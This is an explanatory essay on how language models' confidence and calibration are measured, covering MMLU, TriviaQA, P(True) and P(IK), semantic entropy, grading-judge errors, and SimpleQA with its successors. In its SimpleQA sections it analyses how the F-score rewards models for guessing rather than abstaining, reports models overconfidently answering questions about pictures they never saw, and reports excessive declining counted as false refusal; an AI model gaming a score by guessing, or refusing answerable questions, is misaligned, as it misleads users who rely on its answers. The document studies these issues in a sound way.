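| No options, lower confidence | 60% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0 |

The exam result doesn't show which of the last two rows will apply. The right confidence for a blind guess among four options is 25%, because the examiner has already narrowed the possibilities. Without the options, the model has to detect its own lack of knowledge.

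The assumption that the model can still produce all 60 answers is generous, because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. If the model knew 15 of the 60 only when it saw them on the list, its score without options drops to 45%. If it gives wrong answers to those 15 questions with 100% confidence, and still has 25% confidence in its other guesses, its ECE rises to 0.25. Partial knowledge also helps less without options, because ruling out two wrong answers gives a model an even chance of being correct only when it has four options to choose from.

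The exam also gives the model no way to abstain. The tester compares only the four letters, and so records an answer and a confidence score even for a model that would have replied "I don't know". Even if the model could abstain, it would get no points for doing so under binary grading. Kalai and colleagues list MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, among the tests graded this way.

With four options, any error penalty above one third of a point would make blind guessing lose points on average. To use such a penalty on a language model, the tester would have to add "I don't know" as a fifth option or let the model reply freely. A fifth option would need its own calibration check, because the models in the 2022 experiment rarely chose "none of the above" when it was correct.

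### Option order and wording

The probability a language model assigns to an option's letter can depend on the letter itself as well as on the answer it labels. Models often assign higher probability to a particular letter or position, so reordering the options can change both a model's answer and its confidence.

For example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 40% to A and 20% to each of B, C and D, whatever the question. It always answers A with 40% confidence. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, it is right 25% of the time and overconfident by 15 percentage points. If 40% of the correct answers happened to be A, the same model would appear perfectly calibrated.

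The tester can remove this preference by asking each question four times, so that every option appears once beside each letter, and averaging the probabilities for each option. In the example, every option gets 25%, which is the right confidence for a model that does no better than chance. This method requires four times as many runs.

Standard ECE can miss a model's preference for one letter, because overconfidence on A and underconfidence on B can cancel out, just as errors in different subjects can. Some researchers therefore also report class-wise ECE, which checks the probabilities for each label separately. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports both measures for its multiple-choice tests.

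Prompt wording also matters, more for some models than others. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy was often similar across question formats, but UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained on other question sets, lost several percentage points of accuracy when they removed one marker from the end of the prompt. A calibration score on an exam therefore applies to a particular model and prompt, and testers need to publish the prompt so that others can reproduce the score.

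### Missing probabilities and near-perfect scores

The standard method needs the model's token probabilities, but many commercial models return only text. Researchers have to use stated confidence or answer frequency to test these models.

Even when a company does provide probabilities, they may contain little information. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) studied systems that pass a question to a stronger model when a cheaper one has low confidence. On MMLU, GPT-4o returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 for 22.7% of the questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini for 45.7%. Temperature scaling cannot separate right from wrong among these answers, because they all have the same score. A more elaborate correction reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MMLU to 4.8%.

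Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which creates a further difficulty. The reasoning usually settles which letter the model will choose, so that letter's probability may be close to 100% even if the reasoning is wrong. This probability measures how well the letter fits the preceding text, but the tester wants to know how likely the whole process was to reach the correct answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also finds that such reasoning can break calibration on free-text answers. Its explanation is that a model is calibrated only if it can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

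The exams have also become too easy. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported a score of 67.6% for Chinchilla, more than the 63.4% that forecasters had expected for June 2023. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues described the best models' results on many mainstream tests as near-perfect, which is why researchers created harder sets such as Humanity's Last Exam.

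Miscalibration is harder to detect when models score highly. If a model answers 95% of the questions correctly, it can report 100% confidence every time and still have an ECE of only 0.05. On MMLU's 14,079 test questions, the same model would make about 700 mistakes, or 12 per subject, too few to measure calibration reliably within most subjects. Errors in the answer key also matter more. If the key is wrong on 1% of the questions and the model answers those correctly, a fifth of its apparent mistakes are actually correct answers.

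Calibration researchers still use MMLU, mainly with smaller open-weight models. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* tests assistants with seven and eight billion parameters. Researchers can read every token probability of such models, and the models still make enough mistakes for a useful test. Some papers now add open-ended questions. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) uses MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and also has GPT-4o Mini grade open-ended responses, since no answer key can list every acceptable wording.

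## Open factual questions

An open factual question has no answer options. Asked "Who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed*?", a model can reply "Jack Higgins", "Higgins", a whole sentence or some other writer's name. The tester must then determine how confident the model was and whether the reply is correct. Both steps are almost automatic on a multiple-choice exam, where the model answers with one of four letters.

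The question comes from TriviaQA, one of the two best-known sets of this kind. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected about 95,000 questions and their answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They designed the set as a reading test and supplied web pages or Wikipedia articles where a model could look for each answer. Calibration researchers usually leave these documents out, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The other set, Natural Questions, consists of real Google Search queries. Its open version, NQ-Open, keeps the queries that people can answer without a particular source text.

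These tests also need a way to judge whether a reply is correct. Joshi and colleagues used exact match, in which a program compares the text of the reply with the stored answer. About 93% of the answers in a sample of 200 were titles of Wikipedia articles, and for such answers the program also accepted Wikipedia's alternative names. It accepted only one form for numbers and free phrases. Many later researchers show the reply and the stored answer to a second language model and ask whether the two mean the same thing.

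### Ten samples and three spellings

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This number is a poor measure of confidence, partly because it shrinks with length. If a model gives every token 90%, a reply of two tokens has a probability of 81% and a reply of ten tokens has 35%. The number also covers only one wording, while the tester wants the total for every wording of the same answer:

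$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{wordings of the answer}} P(s)$$

Nobody can list all the wordings, so researchers estimate the total from the answer frequency. Suppose ten samples for the question about the novel look like this:

| Reply | Samples | Answer it gives |
|---|---|---|
| "Jack Higgins" | 3 | Jack Higgins |
| "Higgins" | 2 | Jack Higgins |
| "It was Jack Higgins" | 1 | Jack Higgins |
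| "Ken Follett" | 2 | Ken Follett |
| "Alistair MacLean" | 1 | Alistair MacLean |
| "Frederick Forsyth" | 1 | Frederick Forsyth |

A program that matches strings finds "Jack Higgins" in three of the ten replies and reports 30% confidence. Grouping the replies by meaning gives six out of ten, or 60%. If the model is right on 60% of the questions where its samples split like this, it is perfectly calibrated, but string matching makes it look underconfident by 30 points. If the other four samples had all been "Ken Follett", string matching would have picked that wrong answer with 40% confidence.

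Grouping replies requires a separate judgement. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) grouped two replies together if each implied the other in the context of the question, and used GPT-3.5 to decide. In one of their examples, some replies dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and treated the model as unsure, although the difference probably didn't matter to the person asking.

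Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of the model's probability for an answer. If the true probability is 60%, about a third of ten-sample sets will contain that answer fewer than five times or more than seven times.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters on four question sets, using a strong language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer. Base models that replied in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, but post-trained models were not. The paper extends the usual explanation for base models' calibration from single tokens to meanings. If a base model gave 70% probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could improve its pretraining score by lowering the probability of every wording of those answers.

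### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues extended their true-or-false test from supplied options to answers that the model writes itself. A second prompt shows the model the question and its proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The probability the model assigns to "(A)" is P(True), its confidence in that answer, so the tester doesn't need to add up the probabilities of different wordings.

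"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested whether models could judge their own answers on TriviaQA and four other tasks: arithmetic, school mathematics problems, short programs, and Lambada, where the model supplies the missing word at the end of a passage. Models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging an examiner's options, perhaps because a model's own answers are ones it already rated as plausible. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them.

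Without solved examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated. It mostly stayed close to 50%, and on arithmetic it was above 50% for almost every answer, right or wrong. Putting twenty solved examples in the prompt made it reasonably well calibrated. The method could therefore be used on new tasks, but its calibration depended on examples from each one. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped.

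P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it writes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the network and trained it using data on whether the model's own answers were right. The model answered each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".

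On new TriviaQA questions, the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated. To see whether the skill carried over, the researchers compared a version trained only on TriviaQA with one trained on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Lambada and Python programs. Neither version was trained on the mathematics problems. The table gives the Brier score (lower is better) and AUROC, which measures only discrimination. AUROC is the chance that a question the model usually gets right receives a higher score than one it usually gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

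| Task | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, TriviaQA only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

A model can remain good at telling which questions it can answer when the task changes, yet become poorly calibrated. The version trained on trivia did this on arithmetic. It separated the sums it could answer from those it couldn't very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic. The trivia-trained version was mostly underconfident on new tasks. On Lambada it gave low scores to everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time.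 Training on four tasks improved calibration on the mathematics problems, but the model was still overconfident there.

A high P(IK), the probability a model gives that it knows the answer, might mean only that a question is easy for any model. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested this by training P(IK) on two models of equal size with different pretraining data, then comparing them on TriviaQA questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On those that only B got right, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. P(IK) therefore seems to reflect some of what each particular model knows, but gaps of five and seven points are small when one model was right and the other wrong.

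### Stated confidence

P(True) and P(IK) need access to a model's probabilities or its training, and in 2023 the companies behind most chat assistants offered neither. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether an assistant could write down its confidence instead. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from the science exam set SciQ, and all 817 from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. The models had to write their own answers, although SciQ and TruthfulQA also exist in multiple-choice form.

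Tian and colleagues prompted the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. For comparison, they sampled ten answers, grouped them by meaning, and measured how often each answer appeared. The table gives the ECE for both methods. They describe their ECE as an average "(squared)" error, so it is safest to compare these figures only with one another.

| Model | TriviaQA, frequency | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, frequency | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, frequency | TruthfulQA, stated |
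|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated for all five models on TriviaQA, but worse for both versions of Claude on SciQ. The question set mattered more than the method. GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.350 on TruthfulQA, so testing only on trivia would have made its calibration look excellent. Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration on TruthfulQA when their base models could see the answer options. The lack of options in the GPT-4 test may explain part of the difference, but so may post-training.

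Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, often improved calibration. It cut GPT-4's ECE on SciQ from 0.201 to 0.056, but raised it slightly on TriviaQA. Small changes to the prompt could also make calibration worse. When GPT-3.5 gave its answer first and its confidence in a second turn, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.068 to 0.131.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect wrong answers that a model makes up arbitrarily and that change from one sample to the next. One of their examples is a medical question about the target of the drug sotorasib, to which a model sometimes replied "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and sometimes "KRAS G12D". Their measure, semantic entropy, uses the whole spread of sampled answers instead of only the most common one. If p_c is the share of samples in meaning group c, then

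$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

This simple version needs only the text of the replies. In the novel example, the shares are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and the entropy is 1.09. Treating every spelling as a separate answer would raise it to 1.70. The entropy would be zero if all ten replies had the same meaning and 2.30 if they had ten different meanings.

The researchers tested six models on 400 questions from each of five sets, including TriviaQA and NQ-Open. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Part of the gain therefore came from grouping differently worded answers that mean the same thing. Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time, such as a misconception it learned from its training data, because all ten samples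 then agree.

An entropy of 1.09 must be converted into a probability of being right before anyone can check its calibration. Much of the later work on open questions has the same limitation. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that about 60% used AUROC, while fewer used calibration measures such as ECE.

### When the judge is wrong

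All of these results depend on a judge. The effect of its mistakes on measured calibration is easy to calculate if they are equally common at every level of confidence. Let a be the true accuracy at some level, f the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and g the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-f) + (1-a)g.$$

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports realistic error rates for two grading methods. On 141 answers to questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and a third set, exact match rejected 48 of the 115 answers that people judged correct (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. On a separate sample, a language model that compared answers with the answer key rejected about 20% of correct answers and accepted about 3% of wrong ones. The table applies these rates to a perfectly calibrated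 model, along with those of a hypothetical judge that rejects 2% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones.

| Confidence and true accuracy | Measured by exact match | Measured by a language model with the key | Measured by a judge with 2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 55% | 76% | 93% |
| 80% | 47% | 65% | 79% |
| 50% | 29% | 41% | 50% |
| 20% | 12% | 18% | 21% |

The distortion is worst at high confidence, where there are more correct answers to reject. With the language model as judge, about four in five of the apparent mistakes at 95% confidence are correct answers. A model that was always right and always 100% confident would have an ECE of 0.20. The errors can also hide miscalibration, since a model that reported 76% confidence and was right 95% of the time would look perfectly calibrated.

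Errors in exact-match grading can lead a developer to make a model worse. Feng and colleagues had two models answer questions and state their confidence, then fitted corrections to that confidence using exact-match grades. On new answers, the corrections improved the Brier score by 0.239 under exact-match grading but worsened it by 0.103 under human grading. They had mostly learned to lower confidence in right answers that exact match rejects. With the corrections, a user who accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence would have lost 57 correct answers per 100 and avoided only 8 more wrong ones. When the researchers repeated the test on 255 new questions, the corrections worsened the human-graded score by only 0.017, which could be due to chance.

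A more lenient program helps only partly. Accepting any reply that contained the stored answer cut wrongful rejections from 48 to 19, but let through 2 of the 26 wrong answers. Language models used as judges have a different weakness, since they make errors where the answer key has gaps. Joshi and colleagues had found such gaps at the start. Of 100 apparent mistakes by an early model, three were valid answers missing from the key, three were marked against a wrong key, and twelve were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars". Feng and colleagues built a judge that also looks up facts when the key isn't enough to decide. It rejected only 8% of correct answers but accepted 7% of wrong ones.

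Other checks of language-model judges are more reassuring. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-4o's grades agreed closely with those of two people and of GPT-5.5 on a sample of 200 judgements. However, all four worked from the same instructions, so they could agree and still share the faults of the answer key. The choice of judge also matters. Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for SciQ and TruthfulQA but switched to GPT-4 for TriviaQA because GPT-3.5 disagreed with a human grader too often.

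Real judges make more mistakes on some kinds of answers than on others. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that answer length can affect both the confidence and the grade. A long reply has a low probability as a string, and a judge that counts shared words may also mark it wrong. Low confidence then appears to predict mistakes even when the reply is correct. The paper recommends using language models as judges, but warns of a similar problem when the same model both produces the confidence and grades the answers.

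Random grading errors lower the scores of good confidence measures more than those of poor ones. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the effect of such errors on AUROC. In a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, flipping 10% of the grades lowers an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.82, but one of 0.60 only to 0.58. Given enough questions, random errors alone would not change how the measures rank, but systematic errors can, so a researcher can favor a measure by choosing which judge grades the answers. When Ielanskyi and colleagues did this deliberately, answer length ranked among the three best confidence measures in 56% of their tests, up from 31%.

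Ilia and Aziz found the same pattern when they compared automated judges with human graders. For one small model on TriviaQA, stated confidence ranked first of seven measures when people graded the answers. Its average rank fell to between second and third with accurate automated judges, and to between fourth and fifth with poor ones. Few researchers would notice such an error, since only 14 of the 61 papers in their survey that used automated judges had checked the judges against human grades.

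### Why these sets gave way

When TriviaQA appeared, the best model that Joshi and colleagues tried answered only 40% of the questions correctly given the supporting documents, while a human reader got about 80%. By 2024, Farquhar and colleagues were withholding the documents because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Nguyen and colleagues called both TriviaQA and Natural Questions saturated. Researchers still use both sets to compare confidence methods.

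As on MMLU, grading errors matter more as scores rise. If a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, a judge that rejects 5% of correct answers adds nearly five false mistakes to the five real ones.

The other weakness was abstention. An exact-match program marks "I don't know" wrong, like any other reply that isn't in the key. Tian and colleagues avoided the problem by telling the models to give a guess and nothing else. Answer frequency also handles abstention badly. If a model replies "I don't know" all ten times, the replies fall into one group and the model appears to be 100% confident. Farquhar and colleagues ran into this when they tested GPT-4 on facts from biographies, so they set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half the replies contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

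How a researcher counts abstentions can change the result. In the first experiment by Feng and colleagues, 37 of the 180 answers that people graded were abstentions. In the repeat on new questions, the harm from the corrected confidence was 0.017 with abstentions left out, which could have been chance, and 0.051 with abstentions counted as failures, which was unlikely to be chance. Joshi and colleagues noted in 2017 that their data could also support a task in which a model must learn when to abstain, but left it for future work. Wei and colleagues gave abstentions a separate grade in SimpleQA, the set they wrote to replace the older ones.

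## Short-answer sets that grade abstention

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). OpenAI announced it in *Introducing SimpleQA* at the end of October 2024. A second model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues describe the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as it can and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about.

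### Questions with one answer

Much of the trouble with open questions came from grading, so OpenAI restricted the questions. The trainers who wrote them could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right, so they had to ask which city or which company. Answers also had to stay the same over time. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first's answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two disagreed or if all their sources came from one website.

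As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Of these, 15 were actually right, 13 were the trainer's mistakes, and 28 were due to faults in the questions. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of the set is faulty. One faulty question asks when the Pacific National Exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but there are two correct answers, 2014 and 2015.

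SimpleQA's questions are hard by design. The trainer writing each question saw replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. Low scores on SimpleQA are therefore weak evidence of how often a model errs in ordinary use. The Decoder (2024), a news site, at first treated the scores as a measure of ordinary errors, then published a correction.

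### How the judge treats a hedge

A ChatGPT model grades each reply using the question and the reference answer. A reply is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if any part contradicts the reference answer, even if the tested model hedges that part. All other replies are graded as not attempted.

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| Malia and Sasha, but the model isn't sure and would have to check | Correct |
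| Perhaps James, with advice to look for newer information | Incorrect |
| Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Incorrect |
| Two children, whose names the model can't give without a web search | Not attempted |

SimpleQA's grading ignores how sure the model sounds. A wrong name that the model describes as an unlikely guess gets the same grade as a wrong name stated as fact, so a model can benefit from its doubt only by withholding the answer. SimpleQA therefore tests one decision, whether to answer, and measures uncertainty much more coarsely than a confidence score does.

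Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the judge on two. That is a far lower error rate than researchers have found for judges on the older open sets, probably because the answers to these questions are harder to dispute.

### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first results, from models long since replaced, show what the third grade adds. The last column gives the score per 100 questions with an error penalty of 1 (correct answers minus wrong ones).

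| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 8.2 | −14.5 |

GPT-4o was well ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in plain accuracy, but it answered almost every question, while Claude declined about a third. Per 100 questions, GPT-4o gave about 9 more right answers than Claude and 25 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, Claude scores higher when each wrong answer loses more than about 0.38 points.

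Wei and colleagues summarized each model's results in a single number, the F-score, and the two score similarly on it. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions the model answered correctly and the percentage of its attempts that were correct. For Claude, these are 28.9% and 44.5%. A model that attempts every question has the same value for both, so its F-score equals its accuracy.

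### Why the F-score still rewards guessing

Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number of questions not attempted. The harmonic mean simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}.$$

Call the denominator D. Suppose the model now answers one question that it had declined, with a chance p of being right. On average the numerator grows by 2p. The denominator grows by 1 whether the guess is right or wrong, because n falls by one and either 2c or 2i rises by two. The guess therefore raises the expected score if

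$$\frac{2c + 2p}{D + 1} > \frac{2c}{D}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > \frac{c}{D} = \frac{F}{2}.$$

A guess pays whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that was 17.5%.

The appendix to the SimpleQA paper proves a weaker result, that a guess with p = 1/2 raises the score whatever the values of c, i and n. This agrees with the formula above, since F can't exceed 1 and so half of it can't exceed 50%. The paper warns that the F-score encourages a model to guess when it is at least 50% sure. This understates the problem, because for every model in the table, a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right was already worth making.

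If Claude had guessed on every question it declined and been right on a fifth of them, it would have added 70 correct answers and 280 wrong ones per 1,000 questions. Its F-score would have risen from 35.0 to 35.9.

The F-score has the same break-even confidence as a scoring rule that deducts F/(2 − F) points for each wrong answer. That penalty is about 0.2 points for a model with an F-score of 0.35 and reaches a full point only for a perfect model. So the F-score does the least to encourage declining in the weakest models, which have the most to gain from it.

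Wei and colleagues credit Adam Kalai, who later co-authored *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, with pointing out the flaw. They propose an ordinary penalty for wrong answers instead, which avoids it. With a penalty of 9, none of the eight models they tested would have scored above zero, since the best was right on only 47% of its attempts.

Even with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, all eight models would have scored below zero. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them all, and Claude 3 Haiku, which got 5% of the questions right, would have beaten GPT-4o. That ranking may be correct for a user who is badly hurt by mistakes, but it makes little sense for someone who wants help with a pub quiz. The paper kept the F-score for its main results, and several later sets did too.

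### Two calibration tests on the same questions

The three grades don't measure calibration, because they don't include the model's confidence. Wei and colleagues measured it in two further tests. One grouped answers by the model's stated confidence, in 15 bins of equal width. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but was well below it for every model.

The other test used the frequency of each answer across 100 samples per question, with answers grouped into 30 bins holding equal numbers of answers. Accuracy again rose with frequency, and the two were roughly equal for o1-preview, the best calibrated model. On both tests, o1-preview was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini, and GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini.

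So the frequency of an answer across o1-preview's samples was a fairly good estimate of its chance of being correct, but the model's stated percentages were too high. On TriviaQA, Tian and colleagues had found that stated confidence was the better calibrated of the two. Difficulty may explain much of the difference. A model that habitually states 90% confidence looks well calibrated on questions it mostly gets right, but badly overconfident on questions chosen because similar models get them wrong.

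That choice of questions can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 candidate questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If the trainers throw out half of those 800 as too easy and keep all 200 that it missed, it is right on 400 of the remaining 600, or 67%, and looks overconfident by 13 points. The effect should be strongest for GPT-4 and its close relatives. Because of this effect, comparisons between models on SimpleQA are more trustworthy than the size of any one model's gap between confidence and accuracy.

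Another weakness of the frequency test is that it grouped answers by matching strings, even though a third of the reference answers are dates, which can be written in many ways. Grouping by meaning might have made o1-preview look overconfident as well.

Both tests asked for a guess, so they don't measure abstention. The paper doesn't show whether the questions a model declined to answer in the main test were the ones on which it would have reported low confidence, though this is an obvious comparison for a set meant to find out whether models "know what they know".

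### Repairs to the questions and the judge

SimpleQA soon became a standard test, and people examined its questions more closely. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google found 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, probably because one trainer had found an easy formula for writing questions. They removed near-duplicates and questions that shared a source, balanced the topics, and corrected or dropped questions whose sources disagreed. They also removed 809 questions because the source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content. The resulting set has 1,000 questions.

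Cleaning made the set easier, so they made it harder again by preferring, among similar questions, those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. On average, models scored almost the same as on the original set. GPT-4o and two newer Claude models scored significantly lower, which is not surprising given which models were used to choose the questions.

To find weak spots in the judge, the researchers had it grade each reply ten times and read the replies whose grades varied most. Numerical answers were one problem. When asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, one reply gave 8,333, and the old judge rejected it. The reference answer is 8,282. The new reference answers give an acceptable range, in this case 8,199 to 8,365.

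The new rule also changed how hedges are graded. A reply that lists several candidates without settling on one now counts as not attempted, whereas the old instructions called it incorrect. If the model settles on a candidate, the judge grades that one. Listing guesses without choosing one is penalized less than before, but it earns no more than "I don't know".

The F-score survived the overhaul, and so did its flaw.

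| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2 |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have nearly the same F-score, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers. The F-score is therefore almost no help in choosing between them for work where errors have serious consequences.

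### Other languages, pictures and fresh questions

*Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) has 3,000 questions in Chinese and uses the same three grades. A language model drafted the questions from sources such as Wikipedia, and two people checked each one. The set addresses the objection that the original's English rankings might not hold in other languages. OpenAI's o1-preview came first overall, but on Chinese culture ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k had an F-score of 61.8 against o1-preview's 45.7.

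Readiness to decline changed less between the languages. GPT-4o declined 1.4% of the Chinese questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 27.4%, not far from their English rates. Declining often does not prove self-knowledge, though. The very small InternLM2.5-1.8B declined 31.1% of the questions but was right on only 7.6% of those it attempted, compared with 63.6% for Claude. He and colleagues also repeated the stated-confidence test. Larger models were better calibrated, but every model was overconfident when it reported confidence above 50%.

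*SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) moved the format to pictures, with 2,025 questions in Chinese and English. A model asked for the birth year of the person in a photograph may fail to recognise the person, or may recognise them but not know the year. To separate these two causes of error, the researchers paired such questions with a simpler one (who is this?), then repeated the original question with the answer to the simpler one supplied. On 569 difficult questions, this raised the accuracy of one open model, InternVL2.5-78B, from 55% to 70%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 56% to 62%, so most of its errors came from something other than recognition.

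The same paper briefly reports a test of abstention, in which the researchers gave eight models the questions without the pictures. A model that noticed the pictures were missing would decline to answer nearly all the questions.

| Model, without the picture | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0% | 7.2% | 90.8% |
| o1-preview | 3.7% | 22.1% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.2% | 31.6% | 63.2% |
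| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.1% | 61.3% | 31.6% |
| Qwen-Max | 7.6% | 70.8% | 21.6% |

Qwen-Max was the most accurate of these five models and Claude the least. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max answered most of the questions about pictures they had not seen. GPT-4o declined most of these questions, so it can abstain, even though it hardly ever did on SimpleQA.

A fixed set of questions can also leak into training data. To address this, *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, generates 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages for each test. Scores still varied by only about one percentage point between runs. Bang and colleagues also object to calling every false answer a hallucination. They reserve the word for output that conflicts with the model's training data or prompt. By their definition, a model trained before the 2024 Olympics that names Tokyo as the latest host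 is out of date but has not hallucinated.

Since most models have presumably trained on Wikipedia, the benchmark counts declining to answer as a failure, a "false refusal". Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% of the questions and was wrong on 27% of the rest. GPT-4o declined 4% and was wrong on 45% of the rest. Under SimpleQA's grading, declining so often could count in Llama's favour. Models don't retain everything they train on, so having trained on a page doesn't make it reasonable to guess about it.

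### Scores in 2026, and the return of plain accuracy

The original SimpleQA's questions cover obscure topics that few users care about. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), another Google benchmark, includes a short-answer set on topics that interest many users, with answers supported by Wikipedia. This set, too, keeps only questions that are difficult for models.

SimpleQA Verified remains in use, but its best scores have risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47% for Claude Opus 4.6 and a best score of 94%. At 94%, a model misses only about 60 of the 1,000 questions, so the set is developing the same problem as MMLU.

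All of these figures are plain accuracy, although the set's own measure is the F-score. A company that uses accuracy as its headline figure has returned to binary grading. The choice of measure hardly matters for Gemini models, because they answer nearly everything, but it matters a great deal for a cautious model such as Claude Opus 4, which has an F-score of 28.3 and an accuracy of 19.2%.

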